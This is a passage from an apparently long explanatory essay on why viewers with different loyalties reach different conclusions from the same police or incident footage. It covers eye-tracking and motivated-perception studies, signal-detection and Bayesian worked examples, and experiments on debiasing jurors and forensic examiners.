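Yale Daily News reports that people who identified strongly with their invented group recalled the other person's actions less accurately, and that the researchers thought inattention to that person might explain this. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the main result, in which loyalty mattered among people who had paid that person a lot of attention.

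Attention might produce some of the pattern without distorting anything. People who have hardly looked at the officer have little to base an opinion on, so many of them will choose a punishment near the middle of the scale. People who have watched him have seen enough to form an opinion, and their opinions differ. This would explain the gap in punishments, but not why loyal viewers remembered what happened less accurately.

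In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan called this the "coolest study of the year", but he described its finding differently than the researchers did. He wrote that participants looked disproportionately at whoever they were motivated to see as the wrongdoer, for example at the officer if they distrusted the police. He concluded that the bias begins before people take in any images, by skewing which parts of the scene they look at. The researchers' own summary reports that where people looked changed how far their identification predicted the punishment they chose, but it does not report that distrust drew their eyes to the officer.

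Kahan's version would be a finding about where viewers look, the first of the six points at which they can differ. The reported result mainly concerns the later points. It also implies, less comfortably, that two viewers could look at an officer equally often and still disagree about him.

The study used deliberately ambiguous clips, so it does not show that close attention divides people over clear footage. Viewers who look closely at the video of Walter Scott's death, for example, will probably just be more certain that he was running away.

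### What draws the eye, and whether it moves the second time

Whether loyalties steer people's gaze is a reasonable question in its own right. Qu-Lee, Granot and colleagues (2019), in *Eyes on Crime*, a conference poster, took it up with a community sample of 152 people. They examined three possible predictors of how much people look at the police in a video:

- how strongly a viewer identifies with the police;
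- how predictable the viewer thinks the police are;
- how malevolent the viewer thinks they are.

Distrust might lead people to watch an officer closely because they consider the officer dangerous, as it would in the street. They might also watch an officer closely because they find the officer hard to predict. The poster's abstract describes these possibilities but doesn't report which of them predicted gaze, so it neither supports nor contradicts Kahan's version.

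The camera's position can also determine whom viewers focus on. Civil Beat's *How Video Evidence Is Presented In Court Can Hold Sway* (2023) describes a study in which white viewers judged dark-skinned civilians more negatively than light-skinned ones when a body camera made the civilian the main focus. An officer's chest camera nearly always does this because it films everyone in the encounter except the officer. If prior attitudes affect judgments of a person more when viewers focus on that person, body cameras will tend to bring out attitudes towards civilians.

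Civil Beat describes an eye-tracking study in which people watched a video twice and their eyes followed very similar paths both times, which left them overconfident in their first impression. The study is probably *The relationship between visual confirmation bias, belief consistency, and belief polarization* (Qu-Lee, Seidel and colleagues, 2022), whose topics include eye tracking, the similarity of gaze patterns and legal decisions. Jurors can usually replay a recording, but if they look at the same places again, they see the same evidence and may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

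A second viewing changed some answers in the YouGov experiment, but those respondents had probably first seen the footage days earlier. The eye-tracking study is closer to the situation of a juror who asks to see the same tape twice in one afternoon.

In their 2018 review, Granot and colleagues argued that people are generally overconfident about what they see in video. Viewers assume that their interpretation of a recording is more accurate and complete than it is, and they are poor at telling their accurate interpretations from their inaccurate ones. The vividness of video makes this harder. Jurors watching a video have a better view than most eyewitnesses but the same limited attention. The reviewers proposed that courts judge the reliability of what people report from a video by adapting the criteria scholars already use for eyewitness testimony.

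### Whether wishes reach vision

These findings don't settle whether loyalties change how things look, because Granot and colleagues asked their questions after the film and so measured interpretation and memory. Psychologists have mostly studied that narrower question with simpler pictures. The best-known case for motivated perception comes from David Dunning and Emily Balcetis, who also worked on the eye-tracking studies.

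Five experiments published in 2006 used ambiguous figures, such as one that could be either the letter B or the number 13. Participants learned that whether a letter or a number appeared on the screen would decide whether they had to drink orange juice or a foul-smelling green mixture. The figure then flashed on the screen. People tended to report whichever interpretation would get them the orange juice.

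Participants could have been lying about what they saw to avoid the green drink. To rule this out, Balcetis and Dunning recorded eye movements, which are harder to fake than a spoken answer. They also used a task in which people decide quickly whether a string of letters is a word. Someone who has just seen a horse should recognise words connected with horses a little faster, whatever she says she saw. Other checks indicated that participants had been aware of only one interpretation at the time, rather than noticing both and picking the convenient one. Balcetis and Dunning concluded that wishes affect processing that happens before awareness.

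A year later they reported similar effects on distance and slope. Students who had freely agreed to cross a campus in a ridiculous costume judged the walk shorter than students given little choice. Students who had chosen to push themselves up a hill while kneeling on a skateboard judged it less steep. The researchers attributed these effects to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having chosen something unpleasant, which people can relieve by finding it less unpleasant.

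In 2016 Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl published *Cognition does not affect perception*, a critique of this kind of research. The objections about El Greco and the rod come from Firestone's later summary of it. The critique lists six ways an experiment can seem to show a change in vision when something else has changed, three of which matter most for video.

Attention is one possible source of the difference. Concentrating on the gap between the two strokes of the B/13 figure makes it easier to see a 13, and concentrating on where the strokes nearly meet makes it easier to see a B. If hoping for orange juice moves someone's attention to the part that favors the reading she wants, her vision still processes that part as it normally would.

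Memory can also produce what looks like an effect on perception. Researchers had reported that people identify briefly flashed words more readily when the words have a moral meaning, which suggested that the visual system favors moral content. Firestone and Scholl found the same advantage for words about fashion, such as "pyjamas", so the effect is not specific to morality. It more likely arose because the moral words were related to one another, and reading one made the next easier to retrieve from memory, as would happen with any list of related words.

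People's answers can also change without any change in what they see or remember, as they did with the rod. The students on the hill judged its slope, and a student who has volunteered for something silly has a motive to play down how hard it was.

The checks in the 2006 experiments make lying an unlikely explanation of the B/13 result. They do much less to answer the objection about attention. A participant whose attention had settled on the part of the figure that fit the interpretation she wanted would sincerely see only that interpretation, and her eye movements and reaction times would match her report. Both sides can accept this account, but they disagree about whether to call it an effect of wishes on perception.

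### Sensitivity and criterion

Much of this dispute is about whether a group's answers changed because its members could see less or because they needed less evidence to say yes. Psychologists have a standard way of measuring the two separately. It assumes that each clip gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of, for example, a shove. Real shoves leave stronger impressions than stumbles on average, but a clumsy stumble can look more like a shove than a gentle shove does. The viewer says "shove" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off.

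Sensitivity (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that shoves and stumbles leave. The criterion (c) is the position of the viewer's cut-off for saying "shove", measured from the midpoint between those two averages. A viewer with a positive c needs more evidence than the midpoint to say "shove", and a viewer with a negative c needs less.

Nobody can observe an impression directly, but researchers can calculate both quantities from two shares. H is the share of real events that the viewer reports, and F is the share of clips without the event in which she reports it anyway. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, then

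z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c.

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. Shares below one half give negative values, and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the formula for sensitivity, and adding them gives the formula for the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

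c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose Ruth and Tomas each judge 100 clips from the stadium gate. Half the clips show a real shove and half show a stumble. A third viewer, Ines, keeps watching the wrong man.

| Viewer | Real shoves reported (of 50) | Stumbles reported as shoves (of 50) | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 30 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| Ruth | 45 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
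| Ines | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Ruth says "shove" 65 times and Tomas 35 times, so they disagree about at least 30 clips. Yet each is right about 75 clips, and they are equally good at telling shoves from stumbles. Ruth catches more of the guilty stewards but also accuses more of the innocent ones, so which of them would make the better juror depends on whether it is worse to miss a guilty steward or to accuse an innocent one.

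Ines and Tomas miss the same number of real shoves, Tomas because he is cautious and Ines because she cannot see what is going on. Testing them only on real shoves would not reveal this difference.

### Why one clip shown once is not enough

A single clip either contains the event or does not. If it does, viewers' answers give an estimate of H but not of F, and the formulas require both. One viewer's answer to one clip does not give a usable H, because H can then only be 0 or 1, and z is infinite at both values.

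Researchers can pool the answers of a whole group, as Kahan and colleagues did with the protest film, but they still have only one share per group. Among egalitarian individualists, those shares were 76% for the clinic story and 45% for the recruitment story. Assume for the moment that the protesters in the film really did block people, so that both figures are values of H. Two quite different accounts then fit the data exactly:

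| Account | d′, clinic | d′, recruitment centre | c, clinic | c, recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the criterion changed | 1.50 | 1.50 | +0.04 | +0.88 |
| Only sensitivity changed | 2.41 | 0.75 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

On the first account, the viewers saw the scene equally well under both stories but demanded much stronger evidence before accusing people whose cause they liked. On the second, they became worse at spotting obstruction when they liked the protesters. Many mixtures of the two would also fit. If the protesters did not block anyone, both percentages are values of F, and the calculation must be redone. Pooling also assumes that viewers share roughly the same cut-off, which is doubtful for a word as loose as "blocking".

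To measure sensitivity, researchers would need many similar clips, some showing the event in question and some not, and an independent record of which clips show it. A football film could supply these if a panel of neutral referees first classified every tackle as a foul or legal.

A change in c could come from a change in how things look or from a change in willingness to say "shove". If distrust made every contact with a steward look slightly more violent to Ruth, real shoves and stumbles alike, all her impressions would strengthen by the same amount. More of them would pass her cut-off, so H and F would both rise. The same would happen if everything looked normal to her and she lowered her cut-off.

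### Timing the decision

Response times can help separate these two possibilities. In a drift-diffusion model, a person deciding between two answers keeps a running total of noisy evidence, which moves up or down until it reaches the boundary for one answer. A person who favours "shove" may start closer to the "shove" boundary before the clip begins. Or she may start midway between the boundaries and count each moment of the clip as slightly more shove-like than it is, so that the total drifts towards "shove".

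A head start toward "shove" and slanted evidence both produce more "shove" answers and faster ones, as *Drift–diffusion modeling reveals that masked faces are preconceived as unfriendly* explains, but the pattern of response times differs. A head start matters most for quick answers, because evidence gradually outweighs it when the decision takes longer. Slanted evidence affects the whole decision, so slow answers are biased too. Researchers fit the drift–diffusion model to hundreds of timed decisions to estimate how much of each bias a person has. As the paper's title suggests, people seem to judge masked faces as unfriendly mostly because of a head start, formed before they have taken in the face.

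Leong, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing*, applied the model to how wishes affect what people see. Participants looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene and earned money for correctly judging which was stronger. They also won or lost money depending on whether another player had bet correctly on what the picture would mostly show, which gave them a reason to hope for one answer. Their own answers had no effect on the bet, so they earned the most by being accurate.

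Participants still leaned towards the answer they were hoping for. In the model, this came partly from a head start for that answer, which the researchers called response bias, and partly from slanted evidence, which they called perceptual bias. Brain scans supported the division. Response bias was associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, before the picture appeared. Perceptual bias was associated with activity in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to faces or to scenes. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, a review of this research, likewise concludes that motivation biases perception and action through separate brain systems.

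This is better evidence than a survey answer, since mistakes cost participants money and the effect appeared in visual areas of the brain. But Leong and colleagues suggest the slant might arise because wanting to see a face draws attention to the face-like parts of the picture, which would strengthen the brain's response to them. Firestone and Scholl would count that as a change of attention, so the experiment only narrows the disagreement.

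People are also biased in how they use evidence when the decision has little to do with vision. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, had participants watch a series of samples and judge whether they were in a good state, in which they would tend to win money, or a bad one. Participants could not change their state, and they earned most by being accurate. They stopped sampling sooner when reaching the pleasant conclusion, and needed a smaller proportion of the evidence to support it. The best-fitting model included both a starting bias towards that conclusion and a bias in how evidence accumulated. Since the samples were easy to make out, the second bias was probably in how people weighed evidence rather than in what they saw, and a similar bias in another experiment need not be visual either.

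Two further sets of experiments suggest that sensitivity changes mainly through attention. In *Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes*, people made a movement and then tried to detect a brief image on a screen. In the first experiment, they were more sensitive (had a higher d′) to images that matched their movement. In the next two, the researchers directed participants' attention separately from their movements, and the advantage disappeared. The combined data from these two experiments were nearly five times more probable if there was no effect on sensitivity than if there was one. Participants were still biased towards reporting what they expected, and in the researchers' model this bias arose in how they accumulated evidence.

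*Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, a 2026 paper, reports four experiments designed to test the competing explanations together. The researchers varied how much was at stake for participants and how well the goal matched their interests. They measured sensitivity and bias while tracking gaze, controlled for attention, and separated perceptual biases from biases in answering. The value of an outcome changed what people answered and where they looked. Where they looked explained the differences in sensitivity and the apparent perceptual bias with ambiguous images.

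That result favours Firestone and Scholl's view of vision and makes gaze more important for anyone studying video, but it only partly applies to the police clips. In the laboratory tasks, someone who looks at the right spot has most of what she needs to answer correctly. In Granot and colleagues' second experiment, people who were all told to watch the officer still disagreed according to their loyalties, because looking at an officer's raised arm does not tell a viewer whether he is defending himself.

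## When different conclusions from the same footage are rational

A viewer who sees an officer raise his arm can reasonably draw on what she already believes about the police to decide whether he is defending himself. Two careful viewers with different prior attitudes can therefore reach different conclusions from the same clip without either making a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how far apart their conclusions should be.

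The rule is simplest with odds. Someone who is 90% sure that an officer acted properly holds odds of 9 to 1 in favour of proper conduct. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A viewer's odds after watching (the posterior odds) should then be

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose 30% of improper arrests and 10% of proper ones would produce footage like a particular clip. The clip is three times as likely if the officer acted improperly, so each viewer should multiply their odds of proper conduct by a likelihood ratio of one third. A viewer who began 90% sure of proper conduct moves from odds of 9:1 to 3:1, or 75%. A viewer who began 40% sure moves from 2:3 to 2:9, or about 18%. The table continues the calculation for more clips of the same strength, each showing a separate incident that bears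 equally on the officer's conduct.

| Clips watched | Viewer who began at 90% | Viewer who began at 40% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 40% | 50 |
| 1 | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| 2 | 50% | 7% | 43 |
| 3 | 25% | 2% | 23 |
| 4 | 10% | 1% | 9 |

Both viewers lost confidence in the officer after the first clip, each dividing their odds by three, yet they disagreed more than before. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* makes the general point that a particular signal can leave two people further apart. Later clips bring the viewers together, but replaying the first would not, because it contains nothing new for someone who took it in the first time.

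A researcher who surveyed these two people only after the first clip would find one at 75% and the other at 18%, and might conclude that at least one was biased. Most of the studies of police footage measured opinions this way. The gaps Sommers found between people who identify more and less with the police could have come partly from viewers who interpreted the clips identically but started with different beliefs.

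### Counting an opinion as evidence

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, illustrate the error with a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. If the student has done well all year, the teacher can reasonably assume that she understood the question. The mistake is to later treat the good mark as independent evidence that she is clever, because the mark was partly based on the teacher's existing opinion of her.

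Rabin and Schrag built a mathematical model of this kind of mistake, which they call confirmatory bias. A person starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true one with the same probability. Once she leans towards either hypothesis, she misreads a certain share of the signals against it as support for it, without knowing that she does so. She reads favourable signals correctly and otherwise applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

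On average, such a person is more confident than she should be. Suppose each signal is right 75% of the time. If she misreads no more than a third of the contrary signals, she will eventually find the truth. If she misreads half of them, she has about a 13% chance of becoming practically certain of the wrong hypothesis, even with unlimited signals. With a bias this strong, more footage does not reliably correct her error, because she misreads the new footage too.

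The model also implies that people who have recently changed their minds tend to be too cautious about their new belief, because they misread much of the evidence for it while they still held the old one. If Ruth had distrusted stewards for years and had only just begun to trust them, she would probably have seen more good conduct than she remembered.

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) offers a reason why people misread signals, which Rabin and Schrag do not explain. In its model, some signals are clear and others are ambiguous. Ambiguous signals are equally likely whichever hypothesis is true (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they should not change anyone's belief. But people interpret each ambiguous signal according to what they currently believe, remember only that interpretation, and then update on it as if the signal had been clear.

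Suppose two viewers watch three clips that have no evidential value, so neither should change her belief. Instead, each counts every clip as 2 to 1 evidence for whatever she already thinks more likely. One begins 60% sure that the officer acted properly. Her odds double with each clip, and her belief rises to 75%, then 86%, then about 92%. The other begins at 40% and falls to 25%, then 14%, then about 8%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to about 85.

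The 2 to 1 weight matches a numerical example in the paper, in which clear signals are right two-thirds of the time. At that accuracy, permanent disagreement becomes possible once more than a quarter of all signals are ambiguous, meaning that two people can watch the same endless series of events and become certain of opposite things.

Guessing is often sensible in the short run. A steward who sees an ambiguous movement in a crowd has to act on the likelier interpretation. It becomes a problem when he forgets that he was guessing. Fryer and colleagues predict that people who must commit to an interpretation of every ambiguous event will polarise faster than people who seldom have to. If they are right, adding a "can't tell" box to a form that offers only "shove" and "trip" could prevent some harm.

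Other biases could have a similar effect. Identity-protective cognition would if people chose the interpretation their group prefers. The slanted evidence Leong and colleagues found in their face-and-scene task resembles the same error happening within seconds.

### The experiment with research summaries

Fryer and colleagues tested their model on 608 people recruited online, using written evidence instead of footage. Participants said how strongly they believed that the death penalty deters murder and that human activity causes rising temperatures. For each topic, they read six short summaries of real research. People in a pilot test had rated two as strongly in favour of the claim, two as strongly against, and two as in between. After each summary, participants rated what it showed on a scale from −8 to +8, without being able to look back at the text. They then stated their beliefs again.

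People's prior beliefs affected how they interpreted the summaries, with a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between people at opposite ends of the belief scale. Fryer and colleagues point out that this is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a rational reader also uses what she knows to interpret unclear evidence. The important test is whether participants then counted their interpretations as new evidence for their beliefs.

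The average rating of the summaries was close to zero, so an unbiased reader should have ended up no further from the neutral midpoint than she began. But 23% of participants moved further from it on climate change and 31% on the death penalty. The paper's abstract reports polarising behaviour in over half of the subjects, a figure (55%) that counts anyone who moved away from the average final belief on at least one of the two topics. On either topic alone it was 33%, so most people did not polarise on any given question. Some who did may just have answered a long scale a little differently the second time. The overall spread of beliefs grew for climate change (p = 0.03) but not detectably for the death penalty (p = 0.45).

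One result fits neither model. Participants slanted their reading of summaries that agreed with their views, but appeared to read those that disagreed fairly accurately. Rabin and Schrag assume the opposite. Fryer and colleagues warn that the comparison may have had too few people to be reliable.

### What would reveal a biased reading

*Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) proves that two people who see the same evidence cannot move in opposite directions on a single question if they use Bayes' rule and agree how probable each observation would be under each possibility. If a clip moves viewers' beliefs in opposite directions, that is therefore much better evidence of bias than if they simply still disagree after watching. To detect opposite movement, researchers have to ask about people's beliefs before the clip, or compare viewers with similar people who did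 not watch.

Baliga and colleagues use a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross to illustrate how the same evidence can move people's beliefs in opposite directions. Seventy undergraduates estimated a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Half learned that her parents were graduates with white-collar jobs and saw her playing in a well-off suburb. The others learned that her parents had blue-collar jobs and saw her playing in a poor part of a city. Some students in each group then watched the same film of the girl answering questions with mixed success.

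| What students believed about the girl | Reading level, without the test film | Reading level, with the test film |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban, graduate parents | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Inner-city, blue-collar parents | 3.90 | 3.71 |

The figures are school grades, so the gap grew from about 0.4 of a grade to almost a whole grade. Darley and Gross assigned the stories at random. However, Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, point out that the two groups' ratings of the girl moved apart on only four of the eight qualities. They also argue that the students were in effect judging two different girls. An ordinary level of concentration might be enough for a child to do well at a good school but not at a poor one, in which case the same film would be favorable evidence about one girl and unfavorable evidence about the other.

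In YouGov's experiment with the Minneapolis videos, independents' views shifted in the same direction as Republicans' on some questions and as Democrats' on another. On those questions, at least, the footage seems to have shifted the views of people with different loyalties in the same direction.

Answers to plain factual questions about what a recording shows are the other useful sign, because clear footage should overwhelm almost any prior belief. Suppose a close-up of the stadium gate is 200 times as probable if the steward's toe touched the kerb as if it did not. A viewer who began 10% sure that it touched should finish at about 96%, and one who began at 60% should finish above 99%. If one group still denies that the toe touched, different starting points cannot explain the disagreement, as they did for the 75% and 18% viewers. The denial does not prove that loyalty distorted the group's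 judgment, because they may have been looking elsewhere, misremembered the clip or answered insincerely.

### When opposite movement is reasonable

Baliga and colleagues' theorem applies only if viewers agree on what the evidence would look like under each possibility, and people often don't. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. Neither has reasoned badly, although one of them is wrong about who has the white pieces.

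The background fact that viewers dispute is often how the clip was selected. Suppose the stadium's owners release the eight seconds in which the steward tips forward. Tomas believes that their system automatically saves eight seconds around any incident. He thinks this footage is twice as likely if the steward tripped as if the steward shoved the man on purpose, so his belief in a trip rises from 60% to 75%. Ruth believes that the owners trimmed the recording to remove an earlier argument. She thinks they would be three times as likely to release this clip if the steward had shoved the man on purpose, so her belief in a trip falls from 50% to 25%. Their beliefs have moved in opposite directions, and both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

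Benoît and Dubra work out a similar case using statistics about the death penalty. A study finds that murders rose in one of two places that adopted the penalty and fell in the other. If places adopt it because murders are about to rise, a fall in one of the two suggests that the penalty deters murder. If they adopt it for political reasons, and murders were going to fall nearly everywhere anyway, a rise in one of the two suggests that it doesn't. In their calculation, one reader goes from 50.1% to 53.0% sure that the penalty deters murder, and another from 47.9% to 46.2%.

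A split between whole groups is harder to explain. Ruth's suspicion of the owners would have to be especially common among people who already distrusted stewards. Otherwise, the pairs of viewers who moved apart would be balanced by pairs who moved together. Many psychologists conclude that people adopt whatever background belief protects their opinion. Benoît and Dubra argue that the two beliefs can become linked without this bias if people formed their opinions from similar evidence. People who have always taken official clips at face value will have come to trust the police through them, and the next clip will add to that trust, while people who have always suspected trimming will have grown more distrustful. Benoît and Dubra's theory predicts that an unfamiliar kind of evidence will not divide people along their old lines, so researchers can test it against simple bias.

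Viewers' beliefs can diverge even when they agree completely about how to interpret the footage, if it links two questions. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows this with an example about economic and immigration policy, which also fits a police video. Suppose an officer reports that a man drew a gun, and the camera shows the man's arm moving but not his hand. The report is accurate and the force was justified if there was a gun, and neither is true if there was not. Learning that the two claims are either both true or both false makes each seem more likely to someone who already leaned towards both, and less likely to someone who leaned against them. With the starting beliefs in Danenberg's example, a viewer who was 62.5% confident of each claim becomes 75% confident of each, and one who was 37.5% confident falls to 25%.

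People can also reasonably shift their views in opposite directions because they paid attention to different things. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias (2026)* argues that people who receive the same article may not take in the same information from it. The same is true of video. If Ruth watched the steward's hands and Tomas watched his feet, they have different evidence, and both may be updating correctly on it.

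These possibilities make bias difficult to prove. Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can fully reject Bayesian updating, because a critic can always propose some background belief that would make a participant's answers rational. Researchers can also compare people's final beliefs with those of an ideal reasoner, as *Bayesian or biased?* does for political beliefs. But calculating that benchmark requires a likelihood ratio, which nobody knows for most real footage.

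A more practical test relies on the fact that people who follow Bayes' rule cannot predict which way their beliefs will move on average. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* uses this property to criticise many rational accounts of polarisation. Before the owners released anything, Ruth was 50% sure that the steward had tripped. Suppose she thought they were equally likely to release a trimmed clip or the full recording. If a trimmed clip would lower her confidence to 25%, the full recording would have to raise it to 75% on average. A researcher could ask her beforehand how she would respond to each. If she expected both to make her more suspicious, she would be treating her distrust as evidence from the footage.

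Dorst himself challenges this test in *Rational Polarization*, arguing that predictable shifts can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it is not obvious. Much disputed footage is ambiguous in this sense, so the test works best with clips whose meaning is fairly clear.

Benoît and Dubra suggest that more evidence on the disputed question will often help less than first settling the background matter that divides people. In a dispute over selection like Ruth and Tomas's, that would mean finding out who chose the eight seconds and what happened before them.

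## Experiments on reducing the influence of prior attitudes

Finding out who trimmed a clip helps only when viewers disagree about how it was selected. Ruth and Tomas could also differ because they looked in different places, interpreted the same movement differently or discussed it with different people. Researchers have tried remedies at each of these stages, but tested only some on video.

| Stage | Remedy | Tested on |
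|---|---|---|
| Attention | Telling viewers to watch everyone involved, or adding a second camera angle | Film of police encounters |
| Interpretation | Asking people to imagine the opposite result | Written accounts of research |
| Information | Hiding case details until examiners have recorded what they see | Fingerprints and DNA |
| Verdict | Having a group discuss the evidence | A filmed trial, and political questions |

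### Telling people to be objective

Courts mostly rely on a simpler method, a judge's instruction to jurors to be fair. In *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2002) tested whether such instructions reduce viewers' tendency to find a confession more voluntary when the camera shows only the suspect.

The researchers staged the trial of Bradley Page, a student who confessed to killing his girlfriend after the police falsely told him that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon. Two cameras filmed actors performing the 30-minute confession, and each of the 205 mock jurors saw one of the two versions during a trial of about three hours. The judge stressed to some jurors that a confession must be reliable and fairly obtained. He gave others the same instruction and also warned them not to let the camera's position influence them. The table shows how many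 jurors found Page guilty.

| Judge's instruction | Camera on both men | Camera on suspect | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 38% | 27 |
| Reliability and fairness, before the confession | 29% | 40% | 11 |
| Reliability and fairness, at the end of the trial | 16% | 30% | 14 |
| Also a warning about the camera, before the confession | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| Also a warning about the camera, at the end of the trial | 0% | 23% | 23 |

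Overall, 31% of participants convicted when the camera faced the suspect and 15% when it showed both men. The instructions made no statistically significant difference, and Lassiter and colleagues concluded that the instructions had failed. That conclusion is too firm, because each group had only 14 to 32 people. The gap between the two camera angles was 22 points smaller with an early warning about the camera than with no instruction, but the margin of error is about 35 points, so the warning could have worked well or done nothing.

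An earlier experiment by the same group gives clearer evidence that effort is not enough. Participants who expected to justify their opinion of a confession to a local judge processed the tape more carefully. Even so, 75% of those who saw the suspect-only version called the confession voluntary, compared with 42% of those who saw both men.

Instructions can also have unintended effects. In *Innocent until Primed*, Young, Levinson and Sinnett (2014) showed mock jurors a video of a federal judge reading jury instructions, then used a computer task to measure what drew their attention. Participants who heard instructions on the presumption of innocence responded faster to Black faces than to white ones, while those who heard other instructions of the same length did not. The task included no footage of events, so it is unknown whether the instruction would change how jurors watch a recording.

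Jurors also can't correct a bias they don't think they have. In a 2018 study of imagined crimes, Jones and colleagues found that people rated themselves more objective than the average American on a nine-point scale, by about a third of a point in the first experiment (84 participants) and about 0.7 of a point in the second (203 participants). Some of them were probably right, but as a group they had no obvious reason to be less biased than other Americans.

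Participants also expected video to help them. In the second experiment, they rated their understanding at 5.44 if they saw the crime live and 6.36 if they also watched a recording afterward. One questionnaire statement was that an observer who pays very close attention can keep her life experiences from affecting her understanding. Granot and colleagues' eye-tracking experiments suggest otherwise, since loyalties mattered most among people who watched the officer closely.

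### Changing where viewers look

People can follow an instruction about where to look more easily than an instruction to be fair. In *One-sighted*, Sternisko, Granot and Balcetis (2017) told participants to give the officer and the civilian equal consideration and attention. This reduced bias in participants' legal judgments, according to *The eyes have it* (2024), a study comparing where officers look with what their body cameras record.

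The result fits with Granot and colleagues' finding that when people were told to watch only the officer, their opinions divided according to how they felt about the police. But watching both people could bring opinions together in two ways. Viewers might notice what the civilian did just before the officer reacted, which would give them better evidence. Or they might see less of the officer and form weaker opinions about him. The second kind of agreement is not much use to a court if it comes from missing the important part. Testing viewers on details of the footage would help distinguish between these explanations.

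Another approach is to change the recording. *Look there!* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2019) compared footage of the same police encounters from different cameras. In the first study, people who watched body camera footage thought the officer's behaviour more justified, and punished him more leniently, than people who watched surveillance footage. In the second, this happened with only one of four encounters, in which the officer used his body to seize the civilian. A camera on his chest shows little of this action. *The eyes have it* summarises the work as showing that adding a third-person view to the body camera footage reduced the bias in some circumstances.

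The New Zealand police adopted a similar remedy in the early 1990s. After reading the first study of camera angle in confessions, they decided to film interrogations with the officer and the suspect both in profile. Lassiter and colleagues recommend the same for the United States, and suggest that pointing the camera at the interrogator may be even better for spotting coercion.

When no second angle exists, viewers can still think about what it might have shown. In *Psychological perspectives on the presentation of video evidence*, Granot and Igliozzi (2023) report pilot data suggesting that telling viewers to consider what is missing from a scene may narrow the gap between people who see body camera footage and people who see dashboard camera footage. Like the work on confessions, this concerns differences between cameras. The instruction would help Ruth and Tomas only if the steward's feet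 were out of the picture and each of them had guessed at what the video didn't show.

In Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, Jones speculates that an expert could reduce people's bias by guiding them through footage. In the second imagined-crime experiment, about two-thirds of participants thought an expert would help them understand body camera footage, and 27% thought they would not need one. No participants received guidance, so the experiment shows only how many people would welcome it.

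### Considering the opposite

The best-known remedy for biased interpretation comes from an experiment with written evidence. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two accounts of research on whether it deters murder, one on each side. Some students read them without special instructions, while others were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror weighing the evidence. A third group was told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result.

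Students without special instructions rated the research that agreed with them more favorably, and said that reading both accounts had strengthened their original view. Students who had tried to be objective did the same. Those who considered the opposite result did neither. The instruction to be fair probably failed because students already believed they were being fair, whereas the question about the opposite result gave students a specific comparison to make.

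This would be easy to adapt to footage. Ruth could ask herself whether she would still say "shove" if the man in the queue had tipped forward and the steward had fallen back. She might then notice that she needs less evidence to accuse a steward than to accuse a customer, which is a difference in criterion. The question wouldn't help if she hadn't seen the kerb. None of the police or protest studies tested this method.

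The remedy can also overcorrect. Someone with good evidence that a claim is false has reason to be more suspicious of a study that supports it, so a perfectly rational reader might fail the opposite-result test by judging the same study differently if its result were reversed.

Kahan and colleagues argued for a check that works in a similar way, in which judges picture who would see a tape differently before calling it conclusive. They did not test it. Their case rests partly on research suggesting that the habits of judging protect judges from some other biases, and they admit that judicial humility alone would make only a modest contribution.

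The advice does have one advantage over an instruction to be objective, because the judge has to predict other people's reactions instead of looking for bias in herself. She would also have outside information. In *Scott v. Harris*, the justices had a dissenting colleague, briefs from public interest groups supporting Harris, and press coverage suggesting that the decision would be controversial. By contrast, Kahan and colleagues see no problem with a judge ruling from a video that shows a customer who is suing a shop tripping over his own shoelace.

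A judge may still be bad at picturing the dissenters. She may know nobody like Linda, or may picture Linda and conclude that Linda is wrong. Researchers could test the advice by having a group of judges rule on the same tape, with a random half doing the check first, and comparing how often each half called the tape conclusive.

### Hiding information until viewers have recorded what they see

Forensic scientists have gone further than courts in controlling what people know before they examine evidence. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints and were told, falsely, that they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings.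 Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original answer.

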